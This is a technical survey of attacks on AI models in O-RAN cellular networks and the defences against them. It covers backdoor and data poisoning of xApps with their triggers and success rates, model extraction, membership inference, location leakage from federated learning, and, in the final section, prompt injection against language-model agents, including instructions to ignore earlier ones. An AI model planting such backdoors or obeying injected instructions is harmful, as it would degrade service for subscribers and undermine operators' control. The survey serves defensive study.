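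One phone among thousands has little effect on an average. In the example above, the attacker needed one false record for every four honest ones to move the boundary to 0.50. A group of hijacked phones could supply a larger share of the records, especially if it concentrated on conditions for which the archive holds few honest ones, such as one quiet cell at night. No published experiment appears to have measured how many phones this would take on a commercial network.

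Training data can also arrive already poisoned. Research teams and suppliers train on public datasets, and *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti et al., 2025) mentions poisoning an open dataset as one method of attack. The best real-world case is still that of SIM-box fraudsters who deliberately let the operator's test calls detect a batch of crude SIM cards, which corrupts the data used to train its next fraud model.

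### When many parties train one model

In federated learning, the server averages the participants' changes to the model, so a single extreme change can outweigh the rest. Suppose ten phones train a model, and nine send a change of +0.10 to a certain weight while the tenth sends −5.00. The average is (0.90 − 5.00) / 10 = −0.41, so the weight falls even though nine of the ten changes would have raised it.

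The server can instead use a *robust aggregation* rule, such as taking the middle value of the proposals, which here is 0.10. Colluding phones can respond by all proposing a value at the edge of the honest range, which shifts the middle value without making them stand out. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) cites research showing that attacks designed for these rules still degrade the shared model. It also describes a conflict between protecting privacy and detecting poisoning. Operators are adopting federated learning partly to comply with data rules, and many systems use *secure aggregation*, which hides each participant's update from the server and so makes a dishonest one harder to find. Extra protection also requires more computing time and communication and loses some accuracy, which is a drawback in a network that needs fast decisions.

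Two defences are designed to exclude dishonest participants. In *FLAegis*, the server discards suspicious updates before combining the rest. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) analyses each device's network traffic instead of its update, and keeps changing which devices take part. In a test with hijacked devices and a model that detects flooding attacks, this excluded malicious models at what the paper calls an acceptable rate and improved accuracy. Traffic analysis would be less effective against an owner who deliberately sends false updates from an otherwise normal phone.

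### An xApp that starves one group of customers

Lacava and colleagues planted a backdoor in an xApp that divides a cell's 50 blocks of spectrum among three slices. The xApp is trained by reinforcement learning. It reads the telemetry, picks one of 21 possible allocations and receives a higher score the better it meets customers' demand. The attacker wants the xApp to give the mobile broadband slice only 3 blocks whenever the trigger appears, for instance to harm a competitor's customers.

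The attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training steps and rewards the xApp for choosing the attacker's allocation there. The team trained on about 35.5 million observations from Colosseum, a large emulator with real radios, and compared two published attacks. *TrojDRL* adds a fixed amount to the score or subtracts it. *SleeperNets* rewrites the scores after a run of decisions is complete, so it can adjust the false reward to what the xApp did. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's allocation.

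| Share of training observations poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 91.6% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A higher poisoning rate does not always help the attacker. Lacava and colleagues are unsure why SleeperNets failed at 25%. They suggest that the model may have treated the altered figures as irrelevant, or that so many false rewards taught it to always choose the attacker's allocation, in which case it would perform too badly for anyone to install it.

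The trigger in the results above was 19 connected phones and a power-headroom value of 15, where power headroom is how much more power a phone could transmit. Both values are within the normal range, but neither occurs in the dataset. A second trigger used impossible values, such as a negative number of packets, and worked about equally well. The first trigger is more serious because a simple range check would catch the second.

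The team then ran a poisoned xApp on a live emulated network with one phone in the broadband slice. When the trigger started after about 21 seconds, the slice's share fell from around 30 blocks to 3, and the phone's download throughput fell by 87% on average. The trigger occasionally failed, and the allocation briefly recovered.

The attacker in these experiments controls the training completely, as a dishonest xApp supplier would. According to Lacava and colleagues, an outsider who can only tamper with the data is less likely to succeed, because the O-RAN specifications require suppliers to train models offline before deployment. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an intermediate case, where the victim trains alongside another company's software. That software poisons the data by the way it acts, with no access to the victim's weights or scores. Corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak success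 rate above 90%, but the experiments did not use network data.

### Removing a trigger from the telemetry

An operator that buys a finished xApp usually can't inspect or retrain it, but does control the telemetry it receives. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) therefore cleans the telemetry before it reaches the xApp.

Normal measurements rise and fall together. Suppose two of them are always equal, as in (2, 2) or (−1, −1). If a trigger adds (1, −1) to (2, 2), the xApp receives (3, 1), which never occurs normally. Replacing it with the nearest normal pair, (2, 2), removes the trigger. A trigger that adds (−3, −3) instead produces (−1, −1), which looks normal and passes through unchanged.

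ORAN-DEFEND does the same with 160 numbers, the last 20 readings of eight measurements such as speed, error rate and signal strength. It uses readings collected in a trusted setting to find the 20 directions in which normal data varies most, then reduces each new set of readings to those directions, a step called *projection*. The system also raises an alarm if the projection changes the readings by an unusually large amount. The calculation is light enough to run on the near-real-time controller.

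The team tested it against four attacks on a simplified xApp with only two actions, one normal and one harmful, using Colosseum data. In some attacks, the attacker intercepts telemetry and scores while the xApp gathers experience. In the others, the attacker corrupts the stored data from which the xApp later learns. In all four, the trigger makes the connection look poor, with lower speeds and more errors.

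In the main test, the team confined the trigger to directions in which normal data hardly varies. The defence then recovered the entire loss of score for all four attacks, and its alarm was nearly perfect. This follows largely from the set-up, because the projection deletes exactly those directions, and an attacker has no reason to accept the restriction. The second test dropped it:

| Attack | How it poisons the training | Share of the trigger outside normal patterns | Loss recovered by projection | Loss recovered by an autoencoder |
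|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | During interaction, only at the steps where the choice matters most | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | Stored data, by rewriting scores | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | Stored data, by inserting invented steps | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | During interaction, throughout about half the runs | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection recovered most of the loss only when nearly the whole trigger was outside the normal patterns. The poisoning regime made no consistent difference, since each regime included one attack where projection recovered almost nothing. The alarm did little better than chance on the three attacks that got through, and sometimes scored triggered readings as more normal than clean ones. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on triggers of this kind, which occur within normal data.

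The autoencoder, trained only on clean readings, did far better because it can learn curved relationships between measurements that a projection misses. Another small network separated triggered readings from clean ones perfectly, but it was trained on examples of both, and an operator who has never seen the trigger has no triggered examples.

Both defences depend on clean reference readings. When 10% of these readings contained the trigger, the projection's recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%. Uddin and colleagues suggest collecting the readings in a controlled test cell, and found that very few were enough in the easy case. They have not yet tried the system on a live controller.

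TrojDRL almost never worked for Lacava and colleagues, whose xApp chooses among 21 allocations. It always worked for Uddin and colleagues, but their xApp chooses between only two actions and they poisoned roughly half the training runs. Success rates measured on a two-action xApp therefore give a poor idea of how easily an attacker could poison a more realistic one.

### Separate models that vote, and what they cost

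An operator that trains its own models can limit the damage from any single record. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which Losada and colleagues tested, a fixed rule assigns each training record to one of *k* groups. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every answer, so a false record can corrupt only one vote.

Suppose there are 15 models and 12 of them vote for the right answer. An attacker who corrupts four of those 12 still leaves a majority of 8 to 7, so changing the result takes at least five false records, each in a different group. More groups make the vote harder to overturn, but each model learns from less data.

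Losada and colleagues measured this trade-off with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. They used 50,000 for training, poisoned 5% to 40% of the data and counted how often the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 15 groups, accuracy stayed around 80% at every level of poisoning. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% of the time at 40%. With 500 groups, each model had only about 100 pictures to learn from, and accuracy was about 50%.

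The guarantee from the vote count does not explain these results. If the rates refer to the whole training set, even 5% means 2,500 false pictures, or about 167 for each of the 15 models, so the attacker had reached every model. The defence worked anyway, perhaps because models trained on different data learn the false pattern unevenly, but nothing guarantees that it would work against a different attack.

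The researchers also measured energy use on a desktop computer. Training 500 models took over 200 watt-hours more than training 15, an increase of more than 10%. The amount of poison made no clear difference. Both setups were versions of the defence, so the comparison does not show how much more energy a defended model uses than an undefended one. The measurements also cover only training and voting on one test set, whereas an operator would have to run all 15 models for every decision. Losada and colleagues add that few defences are quick enough for O-RAN's time limits.

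The test used no network data. It still supports the general trade-off that more groups increase resistance and energy use but lower accuracy, because this follows from how the method works. The 80% figure can't be applied to a traffic forecaster, and 15 may be the wrong number of groups for one. Unlike a collection of unrelated pictures, telemetry includes long series of similar records from the same phone. If the rule spread these over all the groups, a single phone sending false records could influence every model. An operator could instead assign records by phone or by cell, so that each source influences only one vote, though nobody seems to have tested this on network data.

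### Checking a supplied model

Voting is no help with a finished model from a supplier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, sort the available checks into six kinds:

| Check | What the investigator tries to establish |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether this is the approved model or a substitute |
| Fingerprinting | Who made it, judging by its behaviour |
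| Extraction | What it can do, by rebuilding its function from its answers |
| Performance | Why it fails, for instance because of a faulty sensor or an attack |
| Malware | Whether it contains a backdoor |
| Chain of custody | Who trained, changed and installed each version |

The team tried two of these on a model that recognises ten Wi-Fi transmitters by small irregularities in their signals. For authentication, they trained the model to give a secret answer to one artificial signal, a *watermark*. The watermark worked 99.95% of the time and survived further training for other devices. They then planted a backdoor by altering and relabelling 15% to 50% of the training samples. Over that range, accuracy on normal signals fell only from 98.4% to 96.9%, and the trigger worked 94% to 98% of the time.

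A detector that examined the network's internal values separated triggered from normal signals with 98.97% accuracy. It needed access to those values and to examples of triggered signals, so it suits an investigation after an incident better than a search for an unknown backdoor. The watermark also survived in the backdoored model. Like the signature on an app's package, the watermark confirms only the model's origin, so a dishonest supplier's model would pass the check.

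*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for an unknown backdoor trigger by trying inputs until something goes wrong, without seeing inside the model. Its target is a simulated controller that assigns phones to cells and sets transmission power. The trigger is a sequence of measurements from one hostile phone. An attacker would need a supplier's help to plant the backdoor, but only an ordinary subscription to trigger it.

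The search builds up sequences of measurements in a simulator, step by step, and scores each by how much it harms the controller's performance. It spends most of its tries on the branches that have done the most harm so far, but keeps some for unexplored ones. A sequence counts as a trigger if the hostile phone breaks another phone's previously stable connection. The table gives the share of searches that found one, compared with an earlier method, PolicyCleanse, and random trial:

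| How readily the backdoor responds to its trigger | Random trial | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search reported no triggers in clean models. It missed about one in four of the stealthiest backdoors, and the team recommends repeating it from different random starting points. If the attempts were independent, three of them together would miss only about 2%. But results varied a good deal within this group, so some backdoors may be harder to find, and repeating the search would help less with those. Detection was also harder when phones were close to the base station, because their strong signals masked the trigger's effect.

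If the operator installs the model despite a known trigger, the same software can watch for inputs that resemble the trigger and simulate alternative actions before the controller responds. This kept the data rate at roughly 95% or more of a clean model's and took 26 milliseconds on average. That is too slow for the near-real-time controller's fastest loops, which run every 10 milliseconds, but fast enough for those that run every 100 milliseconds or more. The method requires a simulator similar enough to the real network that the trigger also does damage in simulation.

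## Confidentiality attacks: copying a model or exposing its data

Confidentiality attacks target either a trained model, which is its vendor's property, or the records used to train it, which describe an operator's subscribers. In *model extraction*, the attacker builds a working copy of the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, contrasts this with attacks that infer private facts about the training data. The two that matter most for cellular networks are *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set, and *model inversion*, which reconstructs inputs from a model's outputs. These attacks don't have to change any decision, so phones keep working normally and the operator has no fault to investigate.

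### Copying the model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the measure of success in model extraction *fidelity*, meaning how closely the copy matches the target. For a target *M* and a copy *M*′, a simple version is

fidelity = share of test inputs *x* for which *M*′(*x*) = *M*(*x*).

This differs from accuracy, because a faithful copy also repeats the target's mistakes.

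An attacker can copy a very simple model with only a few queries. Suppose a predictor calculates a phone's speed as *T* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *c*, where *a* is signal quality and *b* is the cell's free capacity. The input (0, 0) returns *c*, (1, 0) returns *w*<sub>1</sub> + *c*, and (0, 1) returns *w*<sub>2</sub> + *c*, so the attacker can work out the whole model from three answers. If the attacker sees only "move" or "stay", each answer gives much less information. The attacker can still search for the point where the answer flips by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the flip. Ten such queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold. A neural network has too many weights for this, so attackers train a surrogate model instead, as Gajjar and colleagues did to prepare an evasion attack.

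*Securing AI Systems* (2025) points out that extraction resembles *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Distillation normally has the owner's consent.

Copying a model saves an attacker more when the correct answers are hard to get elsewhere. A phone's actual speed appears in the telemetry moments after the forecast, so a rival that can read the telemetry can train its own speed predictor on measured speeds, which are better training data than another model's predictions. A fraud classifier is a more attractive target because its labels come from test calls and investigations. A controller trained by long trial and error in a simulator may also be worth copying.

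### Testing whether a record was in the training set

Models often give more accurate or more confident answers on records they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise this difference. Because the attacker doesn't know the target's training set, the method uses *shadow models*, which imitate the target but are trained on the attacker's own data, so the attacker knows which records they were trained on. They tested the attack on classifiers trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was in hospital.

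The simplest test needs no second model. If ℓ measures how far the model's answer *f*(*x*) is from the true value *y*, the attacker decides

member if ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) < τ,

where τ is a threshold. Shi and Sagduyu showed that such attacks also apply to radio models: in *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (2021), the attack reveals whether the training data included a particular device, signal or radio environment.

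Suppose an operator trains a speed predictor only on phones that one cell served in March. For most phones the prediction is off by about 0.6 megabits per second, but for one phone's record it is off by only 0.02. An attacker who uses an error threshold of τ = 0.1 concludes that the record was in the training set, and so that the cell served this phone in March. If the operator had trained on its whole network, membership would show only that the phone's owner was a customer.

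To test a record, the attacker needs all of its fields, including the speed the phone actually got. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) also lists partial knowledge of the training data as a condition for the attack, even for an attacker who only sends queries.

### What a positive result is worth

Two rates describe a membership test. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is its recall, the share of members that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If π is the share of members among the records tested, the test's precision, the chance that a flagged record really is a member, is

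π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

*CoLA* (2026) provides realistic rates, though for image models. In one of its settings, with models trained on a fifth of the available data, an established attack called LiRA caught 16% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The paper's own attack caught 42%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 phone records, with the share of flags that are correct in brackets:

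| Members among the records | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members LiRA flags | Members the stronger attack flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,950 | 160 (3%) | 420 (8%) |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 1,600 (26%) | 4,200 (48%) |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 8,000 (76%) | 21,000 (89%) |

When few records are members, nearly all the flags are wrong, even with the stronger attack. Researchers therefore usually judge an attack by its true positive rate at a low false positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. In the first row, an attack that caught 5% of members and flagged 0.1% of non-members would produce 50 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so 34% of its flags would be correct.

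The last row also applies to an attacker who targets one person and already thinks there is a 50% chance that her phone was in the cell. A flag from LiRA raises that probability to 76%, while no flag lowers it only to 47%. An attacker with many records from the same phone could combine the results, but each extra record adds less information because a phone's records resemble one another.

### A malicious xApp and the traffic-steering model

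Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, analysed what a malicious xApp could learn from a traffic-steering system much like the one that moved the train passenger. They assumed that the xApp could read and write the shared data layer. In support, they cite the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security working group, which had found that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. They describe four attacks:

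- *Leakages for inference.* The xApp searches the shared store for leftover training data and compares it with what the attacker knows about a person. A match could reveal that a certain phone was connected to a certain cell or used a certain application.
- *Poisoning for inference.* The xApp alters or invents entries for the person's phone, then watches the forecasts and steering policies for signs that the model was trained on that person's data.
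- *Scraping for extraction.* The xApp collects training data or live inputs and works out how the model's answers depend on them.
- *Poisoning for extraction.* The xApp feeds in altered data while the model is learning and infers its logic from the way the answers change.

Dayaratne and colleagues describe these attacks but ran no experiments and give no success rates, and some of their reasoning has gaps. An attacker who finds a person's training record in the store doesn't need membership inference. The second attack is also incomplete as they describe it, because forecasts change whenever their inputs change, whether or not the phone's earlier records were in the training set. The attacker would have to wait until the operator retrained the model on the altered entries, then check whether its forecasts for that phone had shifted. Operators may do such retraining, since *Security and Privacy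 in O-RAN for 6G* describes xApp and rApp models being continuously retrained on telemetry.

The team proposes three defences, each with an open research question. The first is a model that either learns how legitimate xApps behave and flags unusual data access, or scans an app's code before installation. The second is finer access control on the shared store. The third is a zero-trust design, in which each xApp gets only the data its task requires, must repeatedly prove its identity and runs in an isolated zone.

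Access control looks the most useful of the proposed defences because all four attacks go through the store. Behaviour monitoring would probably miss an xApp that quietly copies data it is allowed to read. Deleting training data from the store after use would take little effort, but it is not among the proposals.

### Location models that memorise journeys

In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) measured how much models that predict where a person will go next retain of their training data. Two of their three datasets were phone-network logs, from Shanghai and Shenzhen, and the third was GPS data from an app in Japan. They trained each model on 2,000 journeys, each covering one person's movements over three days in half-hour steps.

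For every training journey they gathered at least 100 unseen journeys with a similar pattern of movement through other places. They then ranked the training journey against this reference set *R* by how probable the model considered each one. *Exposure*, a measure from research on language models, is

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>|*R*| − log<sub>2</sub>(rank).

With 1,024 reference journeys, a training journey ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 512th has an exposure of 1. If a model learned only general patterns, about 10% of its training journeys should rank in the top tenth. For a simple recurrent neural network, the share was 67% in Shenzhen, 22% in Shanghai and 89% in Japan.

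In Shenzhen, the model memorised people with regular habits most. In other fields, the records that leak are often the unusual ones, so an operator that protected only its most unusual customers would miss many of the people at risk.

The team also tried to extract journeys from the model. In one test the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours and had the model fill in the rest of the three days. In another the attacker knew someone's home and looked for their workplace. Journeys the model had memorised more strongly generally took fewer attempts to recover, but the strength of this link varied between datasets. The paper does not report the share of journeys an attacker would recover.

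These figures may overstate the risk for a commercial network. An operator could train on millions of journeys, and its model might retain less of each. The researchers also filled gaps in the night and working hours with each person's presumed home and workplace, which made the journeys more regular than the original logs. The reference journeys may also pass through places that the 2,000 training journeys rarely visited, so part of the measured preference could be for familiar places. The researchers leave separating popular places from personal routines to future work.

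### Reconstructing inputs and locations

In model inversion, the attacker sees an output *z* and looks for the input that most probably produced it. *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers* (2025) writes this as maximising *p*(*x*|*z*), and by Bayes' rule the best guess is

*x̂* = arg max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*x*).

The first factor measures how well a candidate input explains the output, and the second measures how plausible the candidate was before the attacker saw the output. If the predictor forecasts 5 megabits per second for a phone, many combinations of signal strength and cell load could have produced that forecast. An attacker who also knows the load can narrow the range of possible signal strengths, and therefore the area where the phone could be.

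Federated learning can reveal more, because each phone sends the server a detailed change to the model instead of a single number. *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps* (2021) showed how to infer a phone's location from these changes. *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely phones can be located this way when they jointly build a *radio map*, a model of signal strength across an area.

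Their model divides a city into grid cells and learns the height of the obstacles in each. A phone's measurements affect only the heights along the line to the base station, and the changes tend to be largest near the phone. If *G*<sub>m</sub> is the phone's change for grid cell *m* and **c**<sub>m</sub> is that cell's position, the attacker estimates the phone's location as a weighted average,

**p̂** = Σ |*G*<sub>m</sub>|<sup>ν</sup> **c**<sub>m</sub> / Σ |*G*<sub>m</sub>|<sup>ν</sup>,

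where a larger ν gives more weight to the largest changes. For example, suppose a phone stands at 0 metres on a street, and its changes for grid cells at 0, 10 and 20 metres are 6, 3 and 1. With ν = 1 the estimate is 50 / 10 = 5 metres, and with ν = 2 it is 110 / 46 = 2.4 metres.

In simulations of a synthetic city, the attacker's error was 7–9 metres in the first round of training and about 30 metres by the 200th. Adding random noise that followed the geography of the updates raised the error to more than 180 metres. This noise made the map about 0.2 dB less accurate than adding the same amount of noise everywhere did, so the loss of accuracy compared with no protection is larger than 0.2 dB.

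A follow-up by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Radio Map Learning for Wireless Digital Twins*, used 700 urban radio maps and a neural network. Here the attacker tries to locate the transmitter that each map describes. The last column converts the published decibel figures into extra map error:

| Defence | Attacker's error | Extra map error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 m | – |
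| Equal noise on the whole update | 36.8 m | 49% |
| Noise only on the parts most closely tied to location | 42.3 m | 12% |
| Same noise budget, spread by a learned rule | 45.6 m | 7% |

Putting noise in the right place therefore protected privacy better, with less loss of usefulness. The learned rule may look somewhat better than it is, because the team used stand-in attackers both to train it and to measure privacy. A base station's position is rarely secret, so the result matters mainly where the transmitter belongs to a private person or an organisation that wants to stay hidden.

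### What the defences cost

**Coarser outputs** give the attacker less information. An answer with *K* possible values reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits, which is 3 bits for eight values. But rounding can change decisions. Under the traffic-steering policy with a 5% threshold, a phone with a forecast of 2.0 megabits per second should move to a neighbouring cell with a forecast of 2.2. If the predictor rounds to the nearest 0.5, both forecasts become 2.0 and the phone stays.

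In *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN*, Armstrong (2026) of Ericsson measured a similar loss on performance data from four operators' networks, with artificial faults added. The system sorts cells into categories and looks for cells that no longer fit their category. Merging small categories until each had at least 30 cells lowered the share of faults found by 4 to 5 percentage points on the three large networks. On the smallest network, with 537 cells, the share fell from 54% to 36%. The limit on leakage changed by only 0.04 bits at most on the large networks.

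Query limits and monitoring for suspicious queries work when the attacker has to query the model. Zhao and colleagues list them among the standard protections for models offered as a cloud service. An xApp on a shared controller may not need to send queries, since it can record the outputs that the target model sends to other apps. In that case, limits on who can read the outputs matter more.

**Watermarks**, the answers to secret inputs that a supplier trains into a model, help prove theft but don't prevent it. Katsis and colleagues note that watermarks don't affect the model's normal performance. With 20 secret inputs and ten possible answers to each, an unrelated model answering at random would match ten or more about 7 times in a million, so a suspect model with ten matches is very probably a copy. Watermarks work best against someone who stole the model file. A surrogate trained only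 on routine answers may not carry the watermark, because its training data may not have included the secret inputs.

**Differential privacy** is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee about individual records. A procedure *A* has it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *S*,

P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

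A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the results. A membership test's true positive rate therefore can't exceed e<sup>ε</sup> times its false positive rate. To train a model this way, developers limit how much each record can change the weights and then add random noise. The 2026 radio-map defence adds noise in a similar way, but Tian and colleagues don't claim a full guarantee for it.

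Armstrong applied differential privacy to an alarm that reports whether a category of cells is failing. The system gives the true answer with probability e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) and the opposite answer otherwise. This shrinks the detector's *margin*, the share of faults it catches minus its share of false alarms. The last column follows from the definition above:

| ε | Chance that the alarm is true | Margin that remains | Most an attacker can catch at 5% false positives |
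|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 46% | 14% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

At ε = 5 the detector performs almost as well as it does without noise, but the privacy guarantee is too weak to be of much use. At ε = 1 the guarantee is meaningful, but the detector performs much worse. On the largest network, the detector without noise caught 90% of faults that affected a whole category, with 26% false alarms. With the noise it would catch 69%, with 39% false alarms.

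Privacy loss also adds up over repeated alarms: by the basic rule for combining releases, 24 hourly alarms at ε = 1 amount to ε = 24 for a day, which guarantees practically no privacy. Armstrong also protects one cell's figures for one hour, not a subscriber's whole history.

### Who would still need such an attack

Someone who can already read subscriber records, as the SK Telecom intruders could, has little reason to infer them from a model. Much of the threat that Dayaratne and colleagues describe would also be redundant if the malicious xApp could read the target's live data, as they assume it can. Membership inference seems especially indirect, because the attacker must already have the person's record and often gets an unreliable answer.

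The attack makes more sense for outsiders who have access to a model but not to the data. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes how an outside company's application can train a model jointly with the operator's network data analytics function, through a gateway if the operator doesn't host the application. Each side keeps its own data, so a curious partner would have a reason to find out what the shared model reveals about the operator's subscribers. Sarikaya and Schott add that some information the operator provides to support this training, such as the locations of candidate phones, is itself sensitive. They describe checking a subscriber's privacy profile before releasing such information as one solution.

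A vendor that reuses a model at several operators creates a similar risk, because each new customer can query a model that may have memorised data about another operator's subscribers. The risk can also remain after an operator deletes the training data. For example, if it deletes its location logs after a year but keeps the predictor it trained on them, a later intruder cannot copy the logs but may try to extract journeys from the predictor.

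Federated learning is a special case because the attack can reveal information the operator doesn't have. The operator knows which cell serves a phone, but the attack locates the phone with an error of 7–9 metres, which is much smaller than most cells. Whoever runs the server could therefore locate phones more precisely than ordinary network records allow, even though federated learning is meant to keep location data on the phone.

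Model extraction suits a different attacker, a competing supplier whose app runs on the same controller. The supplier can often read the same telemetry as its rival, so it would gain little from stealing subscriber data. Extracting the rival's model, however, could give it tuned decision rules that may have taken years to develop.

Operators can use these attacks themselves to check what a model reveals before they share it. Kouam and colleagues found that calculating the memorisation measures takes only a few seconds once the reference journeys exist and the model has scored them.

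## Attacks that do not fit the three classes

Each of the three classes of attack requires a different repair. After evasion, the operator needs to correct or check the model's inputs. After poisoning, it needs a clean model. After a confidentiality attack, it needs to restrict who can query the model or read its answers. Some attacks on network AI require two of these repairs, and others require none of them.

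### One false report to a model that keeps learning

Suppose a speed predictor goes on learning while it runs. Its forecast for a neighbouring cell is a running average *m*, and after each report *x* the software replaces *m* with 0.8*m* + 0.2*x*. A phone gets 2.0 megabits per second in its current cell, and the neighbour really offers 2.0 as well. With a 5% threshold, the phone should stay unless the neighbour's forecast exceeds 2.0 / 0.95, or about 2.105. The neighbour sends one false report, then honest ones:

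| Report | Value | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false) | 3.0 | 2.20 | Move |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.16 | Move |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.13 | Move |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.10 | Stay |

The decision after report 1 is wrong because the input is false, which is evasion. The inputs in reports 2 and 3 are true, but the decisions after them are still wrong because the model has learned a wrong value, which is poisoning.

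The label also depends on how an engineer describes the software. A fixed formula produces the same forecasts if it gives the latest report a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and so on. That version does not learn, so all three wrong decisions count as evasion. The channel-quality model that Apruzzese and colleagues attacked worked this way, with fixed weights and a memory of the last 30 reports. In either version, the operator has to find and remove the stored false value.

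The three classes can be hard to separate, as a test in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024) shows. When 100 hijacked devices among 10,000 subscribers generated false journeys, the accuracy of a model that predicts where phones will go next fell from 75% to 40%. Wrong predictions for the hijacked devices alone, 1% of subscribers, could hardly account for a 35-point drop. Either the false journeys also worsened predictions for other phones, or they made up far more than 1% of the recorded movements.

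Loosely calling false live reports "poisoning" can lead an operator to retrain the model, which is useless if the model never changed. *A Trust-By-Learning Framework for Secure 6G Wireless Networks* (Munir, Proddatoori and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls tampering with network metrics a poisoning attack. A simple check is to give a clean copy of the model the same inputs. If the copy makes the same mistake, the inputs are at fault.

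### Copying as a first step

In experiments by Gajjar and colleagues, a malicious app copied a model only to mislead it, but a rival supplier could copy a model the same way to steal it. An operator that sees only the copying can't tell which purpose it serves, though it may have a chance to act before any evasion starts.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, collect other cases where one attack helps another. A copied model can help an attacker recover training data, and poisoned training data can make membership inference easier. One attack can also hinder another. For example, a backdoor can make a model harder to copy. The three classes therefore suit the steps of an attack better than a whole campaign.

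### A jammer that reads the network's analytics

Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder*, measured the effect of a jammer that gets live analytics from an approved Y1 customer and transmits only when the cell is busy. The attack misleads no model at all. The team used real radios, one phone and analytics that arrived once a second. In the main test, the phone received data at 4 megabits per second for about 75% of the time:

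| Jammer | Share of time transmitting | Data blocks lost | Drop in download speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.7% | – |
| Always on | 100% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| At random times | 56% | 34.5% | 23.4% |
| Guided by analytics | 73% | 61.5% | 40.5% |

The guided jammer transmitted 27% less than the always-on jammer. That reduction is close to the share of time the phone was idle, so a guided jammer would save almost nothing in a cell that is never idle.

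In a second test, the team limited how long the jammer could transmit and varied the traffic. When the jammer could transmit up to 25% of the time, targeting the busiest periods cut speed by 18.1%, compared with 11.9% for random jamming. With a 10% limit, the figures were 11.5% and 11.1%, so the analytics made practically no difference.

The Y1 specification doesn't define how to check what an approved customer does with the data. Delaying the analytics or making them less detailed would probably hinder the jammer, but it would also hurt honest customers who need current figures. Neither measure would stop every jammer of this kind. *When the UE Turns Adversary* (2026) describes one that needs neither analytics nor AI, because it gets its timing from a compromised phone that reads the base station's scheduling messages.

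### Hostile text in an agent's input

A *prompt* is the text a language model receives, usually containing both instructions and material to work on. The model cannot reliably distinguish the two. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into the text so that the model follows them. The injection is *indirect* if the attacker hides the instructions in something the model reads, such as a log or a fault report.

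Most network models take a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can only change those numbers. An agent reads system logs, messages from several vendors' software and devices' descriptions of themselves. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that if one protocol connects all the agents, an injection at the network's edge could spread to the core. It considers such a network too vulnerable to deploy without much better safeguards.

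*PROMPTGUARD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of injection against an xApp whose language model divides spectrum between slices. The attacker can add false telemetry, add commands, or tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. False telemetry is ordinary evasion in words instead of numbers. Commands differ from evasion because the attacker doesn't need to know where the model's decision boundary lies.

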